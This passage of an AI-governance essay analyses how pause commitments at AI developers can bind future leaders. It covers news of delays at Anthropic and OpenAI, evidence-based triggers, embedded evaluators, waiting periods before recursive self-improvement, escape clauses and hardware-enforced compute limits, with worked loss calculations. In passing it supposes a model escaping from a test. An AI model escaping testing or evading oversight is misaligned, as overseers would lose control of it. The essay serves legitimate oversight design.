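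News reports were unclear about whether the last delay in the table applied to training or release. Nolan writes that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next model, but the article's headline refers to its release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a pause in general release. If a company delays only the release, it still has the model, so thieves can steal it, it can escape from a test, and staff can use it to build the next one. Delaying training postpones these dangers too, although the company's existing models can still help with research meanwhile. If METR's estimate is right, six weeks without progress would also set Anthropic back about as far as twelve weeks would have before October 2025.

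Amodei presented the November delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident. According to Nolan, Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei also announced a short trial of a waiting period between models.

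Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the delay. Investors may have thought six weeks was harmless, or seen the delay as a sign that the company was well run. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Because the shares rose, the delay did not test whether Amodei would hold back while the share price was falling. Anthropic had also set its offering price 12 days before the announcement, so a bad reaction could no longer reduce what it raised. OpenAI paused in August while still preparing its own share sale, so its decision is somewhat stronger evidence of restraint under financial pressure.

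The delays show that leaders with discretion sometimes use it to stop, but not what the same leaders would do if a pause had to last a year and a rival was catching up. Karnofsky thought that meeting Anthropic's old security standard might have required a pause of years, and none of the delays in the table was nearly that long.

There is also no case of a binding commitment that held against leaders who wanted to be released, so nobody can compare binding leaders with leaving them free. The closest case is the slowing of Astra, but OpenAI's leaders were free to rewrite the framework that called for it, and they might have slowed down without the framework. Drafters choosing between a fixed pause and a free successor would need to know what share of alarms a successor would explain away. The public record lists alarms that leaders heeded, but if they considered other pauses and decided against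 them, they had no reason to announce it.

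## Forms of binding that leave room for new evidence

Drafters have options besides imposing a fixed pause or leaving the successor free. They can make a clause's terms depend on evidence, let an outsider interpret that evidence, and set how long the clause lasts and the consequences of breaking it.

### A trigger that names evidence

A clause that orders a halt on a particular date takes effect whatever people have learned by then, while a halt triggered by a test result depends on what the test shows. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal for frontier safety frameworks, presented such triggers as acceptable to people with opposite views of the danger. Someone who thinks AI is close to catastrophic expects the tests to trigger a halt, and someone who thinks the worry is premature expects them to find nothing. But METR warned that the science of testing was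 very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, also doubt that anyone can list all the worrying abilities in advance. A trigger can work without such a list if it compares new models with earlier ones. The forum user annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that covers a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the process. A minimum level of ability would exempt harmless models from the rule.

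A company in a hurry would then argue that its new model was only a small improvement, so annawang adds a penalty for developers that wrongly claim an exemption. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, but a limit based on it alone would stay the same whatever tests of the resulting models showed.

### An outside judge

Someone also has to decide whether the successor is reading the evidence fairly. A psychiatric assessor can test whether a patient has decision-making capacity, but a chief executive under commercial pressure would easily pass that test. Whoever assesses her reasoning would have to check what evidence she left out and whether she examined reassuring results as closely as alarming ones.

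Embedded evaluators could do this. They are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, so they can read more than the company chooses to show the board. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its rivals. In October, it agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei adds that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry.

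The evaluators' independence depends partly on who appoints them. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company chooses them, and they may go easy on it to keep their access. A government may appoint people who share its wish to stay ahead of other countries, much as some governments pick compliant central bankers. A public agency could reduce both risks by licensing a pool of evaluators, assigning them to companies for fixed terms and paying them from a fee on every developer. Anthropic planned to publish its own proposal on evaluators' funding, access and independence by December 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

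Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model's release and its training or use inside the company, under a process designed to prevent arbitrary decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he expects disputed judgment calls under any process, because nobody yet knows how to assess the risks well. He still prefers giving governments this power to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

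### A limit on speed that leaves caution free

In the delegation model, the best rule for a successor who errs only by going too fast was a ceiling. International trade law uses the same kind of limit. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how governments negotiate a cap on a tariff and may set any lower rate on their own, but must show that circumstances justify going above the cap. Under a similar rule at an AI developer, the chief executive could stop a training run alone but would need someone else's agreement to go beyond the limit.

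If stopping is easy and restarting is hard, however, she may hesitate to stop on a weak suspicion. A clause can reduce this problem by letting her end any pause it didn't require.

The cautious choice isn't always obvious. Annawang describes a hypothetical case in which a harmful model is already doing damage when its developer finishes training a patched model that could counter it. Holding back the patched model might then be the more dangerous choice. The proposal lets an auditor approve one named version for that incident only, and the standards body must then confirm or revoke the approval.

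### A delay before a risky step

A delay gives other people time to examine the evidence, besides letting a panic pass. On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

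Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The wait applies only to that research, so Anthropic could use the new model for safety research or other work at once. The Straits Times attributed the gap between the two figures to investor pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

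Forecasters estimated how much time each wait would buy:

| Outcome | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | 37 days |

The last row comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. They explain that the waits delay ASI so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September Amodei had written of gaining "even an extra year or two". Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car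 doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought the new offer amounted to slowing to 85.

For a board deciding whether to trust a successor, what people learn during a delay matters more than how much the delay slows progress. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Yet Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. A delay that barely slows progress can therefore still be useful if people use the time.

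Annawang proposes a waiting period for testing. The developer files a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and for the next ten days may use that version only for safety testing. The period could rise to 90 days, because problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to appear. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime, because Annawang fears that developers would submit fewer versions for testing if the wait also blocked training.

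The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarizes the argument that a company that doesn't trust the public with a model certainly shouldn't trust the model to help build its successor. Starting the wait at public release would let many more people look for problems during it, but would also give the company a reason to release the model too early.

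### An expiry date with renewal

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, because someone has to argue for the rule again using current evidence. It fails if a successor who dislikes the rule can wait for it to end.

The effect of an expiring rule depends heavily on what happens if nobody renews it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a computer chip whose rules have expired could fall back on a simple, fairly restrictive set while still allowing tasks that are small or known to be safe. A company's clause could similarly provide that, if it lapsed, the company could keep selling the models it had already cleared but could not train more powerful ones. The successor would then have a reason to agree to a renewal. But people who wanted a permanent halt could get one by refusing to renew, so the fallback needs an end date too.

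Petrie and colleagues also recommend renewing a commitment well before it runs out, so that the others have some warning if someone fails to renew on time. A milder arrangement sets a deadline and requires anyone who misses it to explain why. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has promised to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or to explain why it hasn't.

### An escape clause with a price

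An escape clause is meant for situations so unusual that nobody could have written a good rule for them. A penalty for using the clause discourages leaders from invoking it in ordinary situations.

In 1992, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but can overrule the banker at a fixed cost. In normal times, overruling would gain the government less than it cost, so the strict policy stands. In a severe enough shock, the gain would exceed the cost. Lohmann (2003) explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the banker anticipates this and gives way just far enough that the government no longer gains by stepping in. The policy therefore changes in emergencies without the government ever overruling the banker.

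The losses assumed earlier show how a price would work in a pause clause. Pausing a safe model loses 10 and releasing a dangerous one loses 40, so if the chance of danger is p, releasing instead of pausing gains 10 − 50p on average. Suppose the successor also gets a private benefit, b, from a release, and has to pay a price, k, to break the clause. She will release the model if:

10 − 50p + b > k

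The drafters would release the model if the chance of danger were below 20 percent. With a private benefit of 5 and no price, the successor releases it at anything below 30 percent. A price of 5 cancels that benefit and returns her threshold to 20 percent. If she had no bias, the same price would make her keep pausing until the chance fell below 10 percent. If a share sale raised her private benefit to 25, she would pay the price and release a model with a 59 percent chance of being dangerous. The drafters therefore have to match the price to her bias, which they can only guess.

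A fixed penalty for breaking a commitment also punishes a leader with a good reason as much as one with a bad reason. Lohmann's later work suggests a remedy. She argues that the penalty comes from an audience that notices the breach and can punish it, and that audiences differ. Voters can throw a government out but won't follow a complicated excuse, while specialists can tell a good excuse from a bad one but have less power. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to the experts who followed the bank, and its reputation did not suffer. An AI developer could similarly explain a broken commitment to evaluators and safety researchers, with a regulator or customers ready to punish a bad excuse.

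Lohmann's model also implies a risk for drafters. An evaluator who expects the board to overrule a harsh finding might soften it just enough to avoid being overruled. Nobody would then invoke the escape clause, and the rule would seem to outsiders to be holding.

Requiring proof is another way to make a commitment harder to escape. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add an audit to the delegation model. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent act freely up to a threshold and request an audit to go further. The audit reveals what she knows, and she may then do whatever the facts justify.

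In the earlier example, the best ceiling for a successor with a bias of 0.3 was 0.7, and the average loss was 0.054. Suppose she can ask for an audit that adds 0.02 to the drafters' loss and lets her go at exactly the safe pace. The drafters can then lower the ceiling to about 0.14, because a successor with good evidence can get past it. The average loss falls to 0.018, including the audits. However, she would ask for an audit in about 86 percent of cases, which would give the evaluators a lot of work.

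In a later version, Halac and Yared find that when audits cost more, it may be best to audit only intermediate choices and leave the highest ones unchecked. Drafters who fear a catastrophe are unlikely to want to exempt the fastest pace from review. Audits in the model also always find the truth, which is hard to assume given METR's doubts about testing.

METR's 2023 escape clause lets a developer keep scaling if it believes the risks from other developers are unacceptably high and it has tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer must keep working with governments on immediate limits that would apply to everyone, itself included. It must also tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its "scaling is no longer safe". OpenAI's framework now also requires public disclosure, which METR's clause did not.

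That admission would be damaging for a leader, since it invites resignations and regulation. But that prospect deters only a leader who accepts that the danger is real. One who thinks the danger is small, or finds it useful to think so, won't invoke the clause and will say that the trigger has not occurred. Drafters therefore need a separate procedure for that claim, preferably an audit rather than an admission.

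### Hardware that holds its owner to a rule

All these terms depend on people to enforce them. Petrie and colleagues propose building some enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip. The second processor could add up the computation that went into a model and block any training run above a limit.

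The owner could then make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. It would place its chips under a rule that it could not remove for a fixed period, and other parties could check that the rule was in place. Two rival developers might each accept a limit on training if the other did. Such a commitment would be closer to Ulysses' ropes than any company policy is, since the board could not vote to loosen it.

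Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2025 that some version of the chips was technically feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure. The chips could not check whether a model was safe, because nobody can define safety precisely enough for that. They would also have trouble detecting a large system that its developer had split into smaller models.

The greater danger is that the chips would enforce a mistake perfectly. If the drafters set the limit too low, the owner would be bound by it until the term ended, even if a larger model were urgently needed for defense. A permanent permission could be just as bad, since people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. Petrie and colleagues warn that nobody could reliably fix errors in the fallback rules later, because it would be hard to make owners install a correction. Terms of a few months would limit the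 damage. Drafters could also use hardware to enforce only simple limits that they would be content to keep even if those proved somewhat wrong.

### The pause clause redrafted

The original clause did not say who would judge the company's safeguards or what to do if a test was wrong. A redraft could use all six features:

| Feature | Term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The clause covers any model substantially more capable than the last one cleared, and any model that fails a test on the evaluators' current list. |
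| Outside judge | Three embedded evaluators, assigned by a public agency, decide whether the safeguards are good enough. If they say no, training stops. |
| One-sided limit | The chief executive may slow down or stop at any time, and may end any pause that the clause did not require. |
| Delay | For 60 days after filing a covered model's fingerprint, the company may use the model only for safety testing. The evaluators may extend this to 90. |
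| Expiry | The clause lapses after a year unless the board and the evaluators renew it. If it lapses, the company may not train more powerful models for six months. |
| Escape | The board may overrule the evaluators if it announces publicly that going ahead is not safe and senior executives give up that year's share awards. |

The drafters would have to put these terms in the charter or in an agreement with a shareholder to keep the next board from repealing them.

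Suppose first that the danger proves smaller than the drafters feared. Three years on, a model fails a test that the chief executive believes detects a harmless skill. She files the fingerprint. The evaluators run their own studies, find that she is right, clear the model and drop the test from their list. The company has lost 60 days, whereas without this process it would have had to pause for as long as the old test stayed in the clause. With rivals only a few months behind, that could still be a serious loss. A law that imposed the same wait on every developer would remove most of this disadvantage. The evaluators might also be slow to admit that the danger is small, because their jobs depend on the danger being taken seriously. In that case, the board could refuse to renew the clause and wait out the six months.

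Now suppose the danger is real and the chief executive needs a share sale to go well. She makes the same request and brings the same file. This time the evaluators find incident reports that her staff left out, and they refuse. She could have the board overrule them, but the board would have to announce that the company was doing something unsafe while she was trying to attract investors. She could claim that the model is only a small improvement, but the evaluators have seen its scores. Her best chance is probably to let the clause lapse. That could take up to 18 months, a long time with a rival close behind, but a patient successor with a loyal board would eventually get her way. She might also put pressure on the evaluators, and nobody outside would notice if they gave in a little.

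The losses used earlier give a rough idea of how accurate the evaluators would have to be. Suppose a needless pause lasts a year, the test is right 80 percent of the time, and the chief executive asks for a release after every alarm. Suppose also that the evaluators clear 80 percent of the safe models that set off an alarm and 5 percent of the dangerous ones, along with every model that sets off no alarm. The average loss under the redrafted clause is then about 4.3, including 1.1 from the 60-day wait. A fixed pause would lose 7, and a free successor who explained away half the alarms would lose 7.9. A free successor would do better than the redrafted clause only if she explained away fewer than about 6 percent of alarms, or could tell false alarms from true ones. But if the evaluators cleared a third of the dangerous models that set off an alarm, the redrafted clause would do no better than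 a fixed pause.
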